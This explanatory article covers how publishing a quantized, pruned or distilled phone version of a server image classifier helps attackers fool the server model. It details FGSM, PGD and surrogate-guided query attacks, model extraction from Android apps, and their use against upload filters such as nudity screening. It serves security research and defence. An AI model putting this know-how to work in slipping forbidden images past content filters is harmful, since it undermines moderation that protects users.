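# Security risks of publishing small versions of commercial AI models, and defences that make the two models less alike

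## Small versions of large models, and how attacks carry over between models

Companies that build services on machine learning often run a large model on their own servers and publish a smaller version for phones and other devices. Outsiders can only send inputs to the large model and see its outputs, but the small model runs on users' own hardware, where a determined user can inspect its internals. An attacker who wants to fool the large model can therefore test attacks on the small one first.

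*Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2022) describes a typical case. A company trains an image model to detect nudity and other unsuitable content, and runs it on its servers to screen the pictures and videos that people upload. It then ships a small version of the model to mobile phones. An attacker can extract the small model from a phone, alter a forbidden picture until that model accepts it, and then upload the picture to try to get it past the server. Google and Apple already ship on-device image filters. Google's classifies media on the phone without sharing data with the company (Siddiqui, 2026, *More Android apps could soon save you from sending accidental nudes*), and Apple's inspects photos and videos that arrive on or leave a child's device (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Communication Safety*). The case described by Hong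 and colleagues also includes a larger model on the server, from which the company derived the phone's filter.

Companies ship small versions of their models because a filter that runs on the phone responds without contacting a server, works offline and can keep private photos on the device. The company also pays for less bandwidth and server time. Organisations are now moving towards running language models on their own hardware for similar reasons. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, list privacy, latency and dependence on cloud providers. The full-size model is usually too demanding for a phone. Han, Tran and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, calculated that a network with a billion connections, run twenty times a second, would draw 12.8 watts just to fetch its weights from memory, well beyond what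 a typical mobile device can supply.

### How a large model becomes a small one

An image classifier of this kind is a neural network, a stack of layers that each multiply the numbers they receive by stored weights and pass the results on. The last layer produces one score per class ("nudity", say, or "harmless"). The weights, with a few other stored numbers, are the model's parameters, and training adjusts them until the scores are right on labelled examples. Engineers can make a small network from a large one in several ways. These methods differ in whether the small network still contains the large one's parameters, which matters a good deal for security.

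Quantization keeps all of them and stores each with fewer bits. Networks normally hold a weight as a 32-bit floating-point number. Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, replace it with an 8-bit integer $q$, which stands for the real value

$$r = S(q - Z)$$

The scale $S$ is the size of one step, and the zero-point $Z$ is the integer that represents exactly zero. Each array of weights has its own $S$ and $Z$, which are set by dividing the range between its smallest and largest weights into 255 equal steps, giving 256 levels. If the weights run from −1 to 1, a step is about 0.008, so rounding changes no weight by more than about 0.004. The values that pass between layers (the activations) are rounded in the same way, so the phone can do nearly all the arithmetic in integers. Rounding a finished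 network works well enough for large models but can greatly reduce the accuracy of small ones. For small models, Jacob and colleagues simulate the rounding during training. The network calculates with rounded weights, while training adjusts the full-precision weights from which they are rounded. An 8-bit model takes up a quarter of the original's space, and its parameters are rounded versions of the original's, apart from any changes made by this extra training.

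Pruning deletes weights from a network. Han and colleagues train the network, remove every connection whose weight falls below a threshold (a multiple of the standard deviation of that layer's weights), then retrain the remaining connections to compensate. They can repeat the cycle to remove more. Retraining starts from the surviving weights because fresh random ones would do worse. The features inside a trained network depend on one another, and training does not find them again once some layers have lost their values. Hong and colleagues raise the share of deleted weights five percentage points at a time until accuracy has dropped by more than 4%, which leaves about half the weights in place. The remaining weights keep their original values unless the network is retrained.

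Distillation carries over the large model's behaviour and none of its parameters. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, start from the observation that a classifier's wrong answers are informative. A picture of a BMW has a tiny chance of passing for a garbage truck, but a far larger one than of passing for a carrot, and those ratios reflect how the large model generalises. To make them visible, distillation softens the probabilities. With $z_i$ as the raw score for class $i$, the probability is

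$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

and the "temperature" $T$, normally 1, goes up. Raw scores of 10, 5 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005 at $T=1$; at $T=5$ they give 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The small model then trains on two objectives at once: to match these soft probabilities at the same high temperature, and to predict the correct labels at temperature 1. It can have any architecture, and its parameters are its own. But training has pushed its outputs towards the large model's on every example, so it is hardly an independent model either.

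A company can also design a compact network and train it from scratch. Engineers designed MobileNet and SqueezeNet by hand around operations that need little memory and computation. Neural architecture search, which produced NASNet, automates the design. In both cases, training starts with new parameters, and nothing is copied from the large model's file. In the setting Hong and colleagues study, the two models still share the training data and the task. The drawback is that a company that wants to serve a new phone, an old phone and a watch may have to design and train three networks.

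Cai, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *Once-for-All*, set out to avoid that repetition. They train one large network from which a developer can later cut smaller networks, without any retraining, to suit each device. Training begins with the network at full size and then fine-tunes it, in stages, so that parts of it also work alone. There are three ways to cut:

- Smaller filters: the centre of a 7×7 filter (the grid of weights that a layer slides across the image) also serves as a 5×5 filter, and the centre of that as a 3×3 one, each after a small learned correction.
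- Fewer layers: within each block of layers, the small network keeps the first few and skips the rest.
- Fewer channels: training ranks a layer's channels by the total size of their weights, and the small network keeps the top ones.

With five blocks and three options for each setting, one network of 7.7 million parameters contains roughly $2 \times 10^{19}$ smaller ones. Each uses the large network's weights, changed only by the filter correction. *DεpS* (2024) keeps the weight sharing but starts shrinking the network when it is about half trained. An attacker who opens a quantized, pruned or once-for-all model therefore finds weights that exactly or nearly match weights on the company's server. With a distilled or separately trained compact model, the attacker has at most a model that behaves like the company's.

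### Adversarial examples and the input gradient

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a model gets it wrong. For images, "slightly" usually means a cap on the change to each pixel. Hong and colleagues use the standard one:

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon = 8/255$$

where $x$ is the original image, $x'$ the altered one, and the expression on the left is the largest change to any single value. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, no colour value may move by more than 8 levels. The cap is a rough stand-in for what a person would fail to notice.

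Within the cap, the attacker needs to know whether to raise or lower each pixel value. Let the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measure how wrong a model with parameters $\theta$ is on image $x$ with correct label $y$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss on fixed images, while an attack keeps $\theta$ fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. The input gradient, $\nabla_x L$, gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value rises. Anyone who has the parameters can find it with little computation using backpropagation, which is also used in training.

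*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the effect of invisible changes on a classifier's answer to many small shifts adding up. Suppose a unit multiplies each of its $n$ inputs by a weight and sums the results. If every input shifts by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average size $m$, the sum moves by $\epsilon m n$. This movement can be large even when $\epsilon$ is small, because $n$ grows with the size of the image. A colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an $\epsilon$ of about 0.031 can move the sum by about $4{,}700m$. Random noise of the same strength does little because its effects mostly cancel.

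From this argument Goodfellow and colleagues derive the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every value by the full allowance, in one step, in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

For a purely linear classifier this is the most damaging change the cap permits. A deep network's loss surface bends, however, and the gradient at the starting image may be a poor guide further out. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give, takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

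$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed changes, $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any value beyond the cap back to it. Hong and colleagues use PGD-10, which takes ten steps of 2/255. Four steps in one direction use up a pixel's allowance, so ten steps leave room to change direction. Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD, which is partly why PGD became the standard test.

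Both formulas contain $\theta$, so both attacks need white-box access. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and a black-box attacker as one with little or no knowledge of the system, who may be able to send it queries. Someone who has extracted a filter from a phone falls between the two, because they have the parameters but not the training data. The parameters are enough for FGSM and PGD, and Hong and colleagues call this white-box access. The attacker still has only black-box access to the large model on the server.

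### Two routes into a black box

One way to attack a model without its parameters is to attack a different model and hope. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, define transfer by counting. If $\delta_x$ is the change that an attacker has worked out for input $x$ on model $f$, the transfer from $f$ to another model $f'$ over a set of inputs $X$ is

$$\Omega_X(f, f') = \big|\{x \in X : f'(x) \neq f'(x + \delta_x)\}\big|$$

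that is, the number of inputs on which the same change also alters the second model's answer. The model $f$ on which the attacker prepares the examples is the surrogate. Without a ready-made surrogate the attacker has to build one, for instance by sending chosen inputs to the target, recording its answers as labels and training a substitute on them. A published model spares the attacker that work. Running PGD on it costs no queries to the server at all, and how often the result carries over depends heavily on how alike the two models are.

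The weakness of transfer attacks is that they get no feedback from the target model. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019) point out in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* that following the surrogate's gradient may lead to a region where the target still answers correctly, and nothing in the procedure corrects for this.

The other route uses the target's own answers to estimate its input gradient. If the server returns confidence scores, the attacker can compute the loss, nudge one pixel value up and then down, and see how the loss responds. That takes two queries per value, or about 300,000 for a single gradient on the photo above. It is cheaper to nudge all the values at once in $q$ random directions $u_i$:

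$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q} \frac{L(x+\sigma u_i, y) - L(x, y)}{\sigma}\, u_i$$

with $\sigma$ a small number. Each direction counts in proportion to how much the loss rose along it, and the average points roughly along the true gradient. The attacker puts $\hat g$ into the PGD loop in place of the gradient that only the company can compute. "Roughly" covers a lot here. In a space of 150,528 dimensions a random direction is almost always nearly at right angles to the gradient, so each query reveals very little, and the attack needs a great many of them. Every query also gives the company a chance to notice, slow down or ban the account.

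Cheng and colleagues join the two routes in a method they call prior-guided random gradient-free estimation, or P-RGF. It samples directions as before but tilts them towards the surrogate's gradient. With $v$ as that gradient scaled to length 1, and $w_i$ as a random direction of length 1 at right angles to it, each query tests

$$u_i = \sqrt{\lambda}\, v + \sqrt{1-\lambda}\, w_i$$

The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how heavily the attack relies on the surrogate. Its best value depends on the number of pixel values $D$, the number of directions $q$, and the cosine $\alpha$ of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's (unrelated to the step size in PGD). If $\alpha^2$ is at most $1/(D+2q-2)$, the surrogate doesn't help and the best $\lambda$ is 0. If $\alpha^2$ is at least $(2q-1)/(D+2q-2)$, the best $\lambda$ is 1, and the method uses the surrogate's gradient as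 its estimate without sampling. For the same photo and ten directions, this upper threshold is a cosine of only about 0.011, where 1 would mean identical directions. It is so low because ten random directions give a very poor estimate of the gradient in that many dimensions, so even a slightly similar surrogate gradient is more accurate.

The attacker cannot compute $\alpha$ directly, because it depends on the target's gradient, but can estimate it using feedback from the target, which plain transfer lacks. The attacker uses one query along $v$ to measure how steeply the target's loss changes in that direction, then divides the result by the length of the gradient. Estimating that length takes a few small random changes to the input, repeated only occasionally. If the loss falls along $v$, the attacker reverses $v$.

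P-RGF assumes that the server returns scores. A filter that only accepts or refuses an upload reveals much less. An attacker would need what NIST calls a decision-based attack, which works from final labels and often takes many more queries. Hong and colleagues studied attacks that see scores because they wanted to design a defence against an attacker with every possible advantage.

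## What a published version gives an attacker, and how the added risk is measured

An attacker without a surrogate can still sometimes fool a large model, given enough queries. The risk a company adds by publishing a small version is how much better the same attacker does with the small model than without it. Hong and colleagues define this comparison precisely using two games between an attacker and a defender, who trains the models.

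### Two games

In Game A the defender trains the large model and lets the attacker send it queries. The attacker takes an ordinary image, alters it within the cap, and wins if the large model then misclassifies it. The cost is the number of queries spent along the way. In Game B the defender also makes a small model and hands it over, parameters included. The attacker may study and attack the small model without limit, but wins only by fooling the large one and pays only for queries to the large one. The added vulnerability is

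$$\Pr[\text{attacker wins Game B}] - \Pr[\text{attacker wins Game A}]$$

In the baseline measurements, the large model was ResNet50, a standard image classifier trained on CIFAR10, a public set of 60,000 small images in ten classes. A query attack with no surrogate fooled it on 28% of test images. P-RGF, using an exact copy of the large model as its surrogate, fooled it on all of them. Publishing the large model would therefore raise the attack success rate by 72 percentage points.

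The difference can also be small because the server is already easy to fool. If attackers win Game A nearly every time, a published version can't raise their success rate much, so the score will be close to zero.

Under the rules, the defender can change how the small model is made but not the large model. Companies tune the large model's training for the highest quality they can get, and Hong and colleagues consider it unacceptable to give up any of that quality for the sake of a phone version. Even so, the task is more modest than defending against adversarial examples in general, because the small model doesn't have to withstand attack. An attacker may fool it every time, as long as publishing it doesn't make the server easier to attack. In 2022, after a decade of research, the best general defences still greatly reduced accuracy, multiplied computation by 100 to 1,000, or did not scale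 to the best models.

A simple way to eliminate the added vulnerability is to train the small model separately, with different data, architecture and settings. Publishing it then adds no vulnerability by definition, because an attacker could have trained such a model without the company's help. However, the company must collect two datasets, maintain two training systems and fix every bug twice. The small model will probably also be less accurate than one derived from the large model. The company could avoid that loss by training a second large model and shrinking it, but that would take even more work.

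The zero depends on what the attacker could have done alone. When Hong and colleagues trained a fresh ResNet50 on the same CIFAR10 data and used it as the surrogate, the fooling rate rose from 28% to 82%. For an attacker who can train such a model, 82% is the proper score for Game A. An attacker who lacks the data or the computing power starts from 28%, and would gain a good deal even from a published model that was trained independently. CIFAR10 is free to download, but a company's collection of forbidden pictures usually isn't, so the lower starting point may be fairer for a real content filter.

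### Fooling rate, query count and relative fooling rate

Hong and colleagues measure query attacks mainly by the fooling rate, which is the share of images on which the attack succeeds within 4,000 queries. When fooling rates are similar, they compare the query count, which is the average number of queries per image.

When many attacks fail, the average query count mostly reflects the fooling rate, because the published averages appear to count every failure as the full 4,000 queries. Without a surrogate, the average on CIFAR10 was 3,047. If failures were counted this way, the 72% of attacks that failed account for 2,880 of that figure, and a successful attack took only about 600 queries. The query count is more informative when nearly all attacks succeed. With the exact copy as surrogate, the average was about 14 queries, hardly more than the ten that P-RGF uses for one estimate of the gradient.

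Transfer attacks send no queries while the attacker prepares the images, so they need a different measure. The obvious one is the accuracy that the large model loses, but this mixes up the strength of the attack with the usefulness of the surrogate. FGSM leaves many images correctly classified even when the attacker has the large model's own parameters. The relative fooling rate (RFR) corrects for that:

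$$\mathrm{RFR} = \frac{A(f_s, S) - A(f_s, S^o)}{A(f_s, S) - A(f_s, S^s)}$$

Here $A(f_s, S)$ is the accuracy of the large model $f_s$ on a set of unaltered images $S$. The set $S^o$ contains adversarial versions of those images made using the published model, and $S^s$ contains versions made using the large model. The numerator is the drop in accuracy from the transferred attack, and the denominator is the drop from a white-box attack.

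In one worked case the large model is a ResNet50 with 92% accuracy, and the published model is a ResNet18, a shallower relative, distilled from it. FGSM examples made on the ResNet18 cut the large model's accuracy by 12 points, to 80%. Examples made on the large model cut it by 61 points, to 31%. For PGD the losses are 70 and 92 points:

$$\mathrm{RFR}_{\text{FGSM}} = \frac{12}{61} \approx 0.20, \qquad \mathrm{RFR}_{\text{PGD}} = \frac{70}{92} \approx 0.76$$

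The figures average 0.18 and 0.70 over five runs. Hong and colleagues also tried an earlier measure of transferability, which gave this pair of models 0.26 for FGSM and 0.18 for PGD. It ranked PGD lower even though PGD lowered accuracy by 70 points and FGSM lowered it by 12.

An RFR of 1 means that the published model is as useful to the attacker as the large model's own parameters. Even then, the large model in this example would still classify 31% of images correctly under FGSM. The natural baseline is the RFR of an independently trained model, not zero. Independently trained ResNet50s averaged 0.17 for FGSM and 0.66 for PGD, so an attacker using PGD could have got most of the distilled model's 0.70 by training their own model.

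### Getting the model out of an app

Game B assumes that the attacker can read the published model's parameters. On Android this often takes little skill. Free software can unpack an app, and according to *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025), most models are stored in one of two standard folders, often with a file extension such as ".tflite" that identifies the format.

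In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2021) examined 46,753 popular apps from American and Chinese stores and found 1,468 that used machine learning. In 41% of these, the developers had not protected the models at all. Encryption gave the others limited protection, because an app usually has to decrypt a model before running it. By watching the apps run, the researchers extracted models from 66% of the protected apps they analysed, using techniques they call unsophisticated. If those apps were typical, models could be extracted from about four in five of the 1,468. Most of the extracted models were commercial products, for tasks such as face recognition, reading bank cards and detecting malware. The researchers contacted twelve major vendors, and five replied. Two had been unaware of the leak or its impact, and two knew of the impact but had no good solution.

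Three years later, Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) published a larger count in *SoK*, covering about 210,000 Android apps. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nayan's team extracted 48.81% of all models, or 33.83% of unique models, from the app packages. Many apps share models; an earlier study found one model in more than 80 apps.

Nayan and colleagues are more sceptical about the harder methods. Copying a model from memory doesn't work on a large scale, because someone has to get past each app's login and trigger the function that loads the model. Many research tools for recovering models from power use or memory traffic performed worse on real models than their papers had reported, or could not be reproduced. These limits matter less for an attacker trying to get past one company's filter, who needs only one model and can spend weeks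 on it.

Having the file may not be enough either, because the attacker also has to know what input the model expects and what its outputs mean. DeMistify, a tool from 2024, avoids this problem by finding and running the parts of the app's own code that feed the model. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that it could reuse the models in 1,250 of 1,511 apps. A company can make all this harder by running the model inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that the rest of the phone cannot read. But these environments run models slowly and have too little memory for large ones.

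### From a model file to a working attack

FGSM and PGD need input gradients, but the file formats used on phones omit the operations needed to compute them. When Hong and colleagues attacked AutoML Vision, a Google service that trains a cloud model and a downloadable one from a customer's data, they had to rebuild a surrogate from the downloaded file and use approximate gradients. The cloud model returned only its predicted class and accepted only whole-number pixel values, so rounding could erase small changes. With this surrogate, the RFR for FGSM was 0.14, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 for other models they had trained for the same task. PGD showed no clear gain. The query attack fooled the cloud model on 20% of images with the downloaded model's help and on 23% without any surrogate.

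Their trial of SageMaker Edge, a comparable Amazon service, had very different results. The device model was functionally identical to the server model except for quantization and the software that runs it. Transfer and query attacks both succeeded nearly every time, and the query attacks needed fewer than 20 queries.

Later work has made the missing gradients available for many models. *Investigating White Box Attacks for On Device Models* (2024) describes a method that converts a phone model, through a common exchange format, into one that supports backpropagation. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that it worked on 92.6% of 244 models from real apps. PGD on the converted models then succeeded 89.03% of the time, compared with 10.23% for black-box attacks. These tests targeted the phone's own model, so they show how well an attacker can exploit the file, but they did not measure transfer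 to a server.

Quantized models pose a further problem for the attacker. Rounding makes the model's output change in steps, so the exact gradient is zero on each step and undefined at the edges, and the attacker can't use it to choose how to change an input. In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by copying the model. They sent 50,000 images to a quantized CIFAR10 classifier of the kind that runs on very small devices, recorded only the predicted classes, and trained an ordinary network on those predictions. Across their two test tasks, such copies agreed with the originals on 82% to 84% of inputs. Adversarial examples made on the copy, within the usual limit of 8/255, cut the original CIFAR10 classifier's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%. The best attack that used the device's confidence scores directly lowered it by only 19.7 points. The researchers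 assume that the attacker has images like those the model was trained on. In Game B, though, the 50,000 queries would be free, because the attacker owns the device.

Attacks between related models have also worked on real apps. In *Robustness of on-device Models* (2021), Huang, Hu and Chen extracted 267 models from a collection of 62,822 Android apps. They chose ten that developers had adapted from MobileNet, a public image model, and made adversarial examples on the public version, using eleven kinds of attack and ten images per app. On average, 23% of the examples succeeded against the app's model, compared with 7% when the researchers used a randomly chosen public model as the surrogate. Success rose with the share of parameters that the app's model had in common with the public version, with a correlation of 0.93. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time against an app for identifying skin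 cancers, which shared 98% of its parameters, and 4% of the time against an app for spotting bad fruit, which shared 30%.

The sample was small, with ten models and ten images for each. In the baseline, every blind attack on one of the models scored exactly two out of ten, as would happen if the model already misclassified those two images before any attack. The surrogate was a public model and the target was a private model derived from it, whereas in Game B both models come from one company. Still, an attacker who knew only which public model the developers had started from did about three times as well as one who didn't. A follow-up attack, included in the survey *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), used the same kind of relationship between models to fool 38 of 53 apps.

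That survey warns that access to a model does not prove an attack is practical. To fool the model on another person's phone, an attacker must also get altered images into that phone's camera or app, and the survey considers it a strong assumption that they can. This obstacle does not arise with the upload filter, because the attacker owns the phone and chooses which picture to send to the server.

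### Copying the large model and learning about its training data

The two games measure only misclassified images, but a published version might also help someone reconstruct the large model. Rezaei and Liu (2019) asked in *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* whether an attacker could recover an original model from its compressed version. An attacker can come close with quantized and pruned models that have not been retrained, because the file holds the original's weights almost exactly, and any weights that pruning deleted were small. A distilled model can at most serve as a starting point for a copy trained on the server's answers, much as Huckelberry and colleagues started their copies from public networks.

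Rezaei and Liu similarly argue that adapting a public model usually changes its early layers little, so a thief who knows the public model has to work out only the last layers. An attack called ArrowMatch also uses a public relative. As Huang, Zheng and colleagues describe it, some phones keep part of a language model in protected hardware and disguise the weights that they process outside it. ArrowMatch recovers the private weights by comparing the disguised weights with those of the public model from which the private one came. But the attacker must already have the disguised weights, and a company's server does not release even those.

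A published model can also reveal information about its training data. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to work out whether a particular record, such as a patient's scan, was in the training set. In model inversion, the attacker tries to reconstruct what the training data looked like. Nayan and colleagues point out that both attacks are easier with the model's parameters than with queries alone. If the small model was trained on the same private data as the large one, publishing it exposes that data to white-box attacks even though the large model stays on the server. Hong and colleagues leave measuring this privacy risk to future work.

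## How much each compression method exposes the large model

Hong and colleagues compared six of the methods described earlier: quantization, pruning, distillation, once-for-all sub-networks, automatically designed compact networks (NASNet) and hand-designed ones (MobileNetV2 and SqueezeNet). They count 19 pairs of one large model and one published small model, though their main table lists 18.

They attacked 1,000 test images for every pair, within the limits on pixel changes and queries already described, and ran the experiment five times. The once-for-all results come from a single pretrained network.

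### Results on CIFAR10

The large model here is the ResNet50 with 91% accuracy that supplied the baselines in the previous section. The first three rows repeat those baselines.

| Attacker's surrogate | Its accuracy | RFR, FGSM | RFR, PGD | Average queries | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the large model | 91.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 14 | 100% |
| Fresh ResNet50, same data | 91.0% | 0.17 | 0.66 | 864 | 82% |
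| None | – | – | – | 3,047 | 28% |
| Quantized to 8 bits | 91.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 14 | 100% |
| Pruned by half | 87.9% | 0.90 | 1.00 | 15 | 100% |
| Distilled into ResNet18 | 87.9% | 0.18 | 0.70 | 752 | 85% |
| Distilled into NASNet | 81.8% | 0.09 | 0.40 | 1,713 | 62% |
| NASNet from scratch | 84.7% | 0.11 | 0.46 | 1,486 | 67% |
| MobileNetV2 from scratch | 91.6% | 0.21 | 0.72 | 656 | 87% |
| SqueezeNet from scratch | 89.1% | 0.11 | 0.45 | 1,508 | 67% |

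The quantized model is as useful to an attacker as the original. Pruning protects the large model hardly any better, even though it removes about half of the weights and lowers accuracy by three points. Only FGSM, the one-step attack, becomes slightly weaker.

The distilled ResNet18 is far less useful to an attacker than either of these. Its fooling rate is 85%, compared with 82% for a fresh ResNet50, and the difference may be chance because the ResNet50 figure varied by about seven points between runs. Hong and colleagues conclude that distillation often raises vulnerability even when the two architectures differ, but the evidence is thin because the table has no ResNet18 trained without distillation. The distilled NASNet was slightly less useful to the attacker than the NASNet trained from scratch. It was also less accurate, which may be part of the reason.

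How much a compact network helps the attacker depends heavily on its architecture. MobileNetV2 helps about as much as a fresh ResNet50, while SqueezeNet and NASNet help noticeably less. Hong and colleagues describe ResNet18 and MobileNetV2 as "ResNet-like", which would explain why attacks built on these two transfer best to a ResNet50. MobileNetV2 was also slightly more accurate than the large model, so on this small task a company could publish it instead of a near-copy of the large model without losing accuracy.

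### Results on ImageNet

ImageNet is a harder test, with photographs of 224 by 224 pixels in 1,000 categories. Hong and colleagues used another ResNet50 and the full once-for-all network as the large models.

| Large model | Attacker's surrogate | Its accuracy | RFR, FGSM | RFR, PGD | Average queries | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (75.3%) | Exact copy | 75.3% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 12 | 100% |
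| | Fresh ResNet50 | 75.3% | 0.34 | 0.74 | 650 | 87% |
| | None | – | – | – | 2,559 | 38% |
| | Quantized to 8 bits | 75.3% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 12 | 100% |
| | Pruned | 73.0% | 0.44 | 0.77 | 601 | 88% |
| | NASNet | 71.1% | 0.15 | 0.31 | 1,952 | 54% |
| | MobileNetV2 | 70.8% | 0.16 | 0.35 | 1,841 | 57% |
| | SqueezeNet | 50.2% | 0.08 | 0.28 | 1,914 | 55% |
| Once-for-all (78.2%) | Exact copy | 78.2% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 13 | 100% |
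| | Separate MobileNetV2 | 72.0% | 0.27 | 0.53 | 1,388 | 67% |
| | None | – | – | – | 2,726 | 34% |
| | Six sub-networks | 70.6–77.0% | 0.65–0.94 | 0.95–1.00 | 22–122 | 98–100% |

The row for the pruned model is odd because pruning exposed the large model almost completely on CIFAR10, yet here the pruned model seems to expose it little more than a fresh ResNet50 does. Elsewhere in the same paper, Hong and colleagues report very different figures for a pruned ImageNet ResNet50 with the same accuracy: an RFR of 0.97 for FGSM and 1.00 for PGD, and success on every image after about 12 queries.

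The large model's accuracy varied between the five runs, but the pruned model's did not. Perhaps the researchers tested one pruned network against five ResNet50s, only one of which was its parent, which would fit both sets of numbers. If the FGSM score was 0.97 on the parent and about 0.31 on each of the others, the average would be 0.44 with a standard deviation of about 0.3. The table gives 0.44 and 0.29. If so, the higher figures apply to a company that prunes its own model.

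The choice of compression method reduces accuracy more on ImageNet than on CIFAR10. Quantization loses no accuracy but leaves the large model fully exposed. MobileNetV2 reduces the fooling rate to 57% but is 4.5 percentage points less accurate than the large model. SqueezeNet is 25 points less accurate and no safer.

The once-for-all results show that removing much of a network to make a smaller one does little to protect the full network. The full network has up to four layers in each block, widens its channels sixfold inside each layer, and uses 7×7 filters. The smallest sub-network has two layers per block, threefold widening and 3×3 filters. An attacker using it as the surrogate still fooled the full network on 98% of images, with an average of 122 queries. The separately trained MobileNetV2 was slightly more accurate than this sub-network (72.0% against 70.6%), but an attacker using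 it needed more than ten times as many queries and succeeded on only 67% of images. For security at least, a company that needed a model of that size would have done better to train one separately.

Further training also does little to separate a copy from its original. Hong and colleagues trained a CIFAR10 ResNet50 for another 200 epochs (passes through the training data), as many as in its original training. The RFR for FGSM fell from 0.82 to 0.54, and the average number of queries rose from 20 to 70. But PGD examples still transferred almost perfectly, and the query attack succeeded as often as before. The fresh ResNet50 had the same architecture and data as the large model and differed mainly in its starting weights, so whether the published model inherits the large model's weights seems to matter a great deal.

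### What "up to 100 times" is measured against

According to the paper's abstract, publishing a small model makes the large one up to 100 times more vulnerable. This factor is based on the number of queries, and its exact value depends on what the attacker could have done without the published model.

An attacker who uses the quantized CIFAR10 model as a surrogate needs 14 queries on average, compared with 3,047 with no surrogate and 864 with a freshly trained ResNet50. These are reductions by factors of about 220 and 62. The once-for-all sub-networks reduce the average by factors of 22 to 127 compared with no surrogate, and 11 to 64 compared with a fresh ResNet50. For the distilled ResNet18, the factors are only 4 and 1.1.

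Failed attacks inflate these ratios, because each appears to count as 4,000 queries. A successful attack took about 600 queries without a surrogate and about 175 with a fresh ResNet50, which is 43 and 13 times as many as with the quantized model. These lower ratios understate the difference, because they leave out the images that were too hard for the weaker attack.

Fooling rates avoid this problem, and they also depend on the baseline:

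| Published model (CIFAR10) | Gain over no surrogate | Gain over a fresh ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantized or pruned | 72 points | 18 points |
| MobileNetV2 | 59 points | 5 points |
| Distilled ResNet18 | 57 points | 3 points |
| NASNet or SqueezeNet from scratch | 39 points | none |
| Distilled NASNet | 34 points | none |

The right-hand column applies when the training data are public. It has no negative entries because an attacker can ignore a published model that works worse than their own. The attacker's own model may work better than the table suggests. In *TREND*, Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet18s on CIFAR10 that differed only in their random starting points. When they ran PGD for 40 steps instead of ten, about 90% of the adversarial examples made on one network also fooled another.

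If the training data are private, as they usually are for a content filter, the middle column is closer to the truth, and every method in the table adds at least 34 points. Distilling a model or training a compact one from scratch is still less dangerous than quantization, but neither makes publication harmless. The true baseline probably lies between the two columns, since a determined attacker can gather similar images or use queries to build a copy.

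### Two commercial services

Amazon's SageMaker Edge belongs in the quantized row, since its edge model was a quantized copy of the server model. A customer who asks such a service for a server model and an edge model may not know how it produced the edge model, and could easily assume that the two are different networks.

Google's small AutoML Vision model should have been the most similar to Google's cloud model, but it was the worst surrogate for the query attack. With it, the attack fooled the cloud model on 20% of images, compared with 29% to 35% for the six other CIFAR10 models that Hong and colleagues used as surrogates. Those six, which included a pruned and a quantized ResNet50, did not come from the cloud model.

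The cause may be the rebuilt model's approximate gradients, or Google may have trained the two models so differently that they have little in common. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations. PGD's RFRs were only 0.07 to 0.13 across all surrogates, even though independent models reached 0.40 or more in the laboratory. This suggests a cause on the server's side, and Hong and colleagues suspect the rounding of pixel values. The RFRs are also less certain here because the formula requires a white-box attack on the large model, which nobody outside Google could carry out.

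The result is therefore weak evidence that AutoML's customers were safe. Researchers have since learned to recover gradients from most phone models, which removes one of the two obstacles. An attacker can also get around the other, rounding, by searching from the start only for changes that are whole numbers of pixel levels.

### Why other studies disagree

Other studies of how well attacks transfer between a network and its compressed versions seem to conflict. In *To Compress or Not to Compress*, Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2018) found that adversarial examples transfer in both directions for pruned and quantized networks. They warned that a firm that ships only a compressed classifier may still help attackers craft examples that work on the original and on every other product derived from it. But in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural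 Networks*, Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019) reported very poor transfer between full-precision and quantized networks, whose input gradients were almost at right angles. Most of the disagreement comes from four differences in what the researchers tested.

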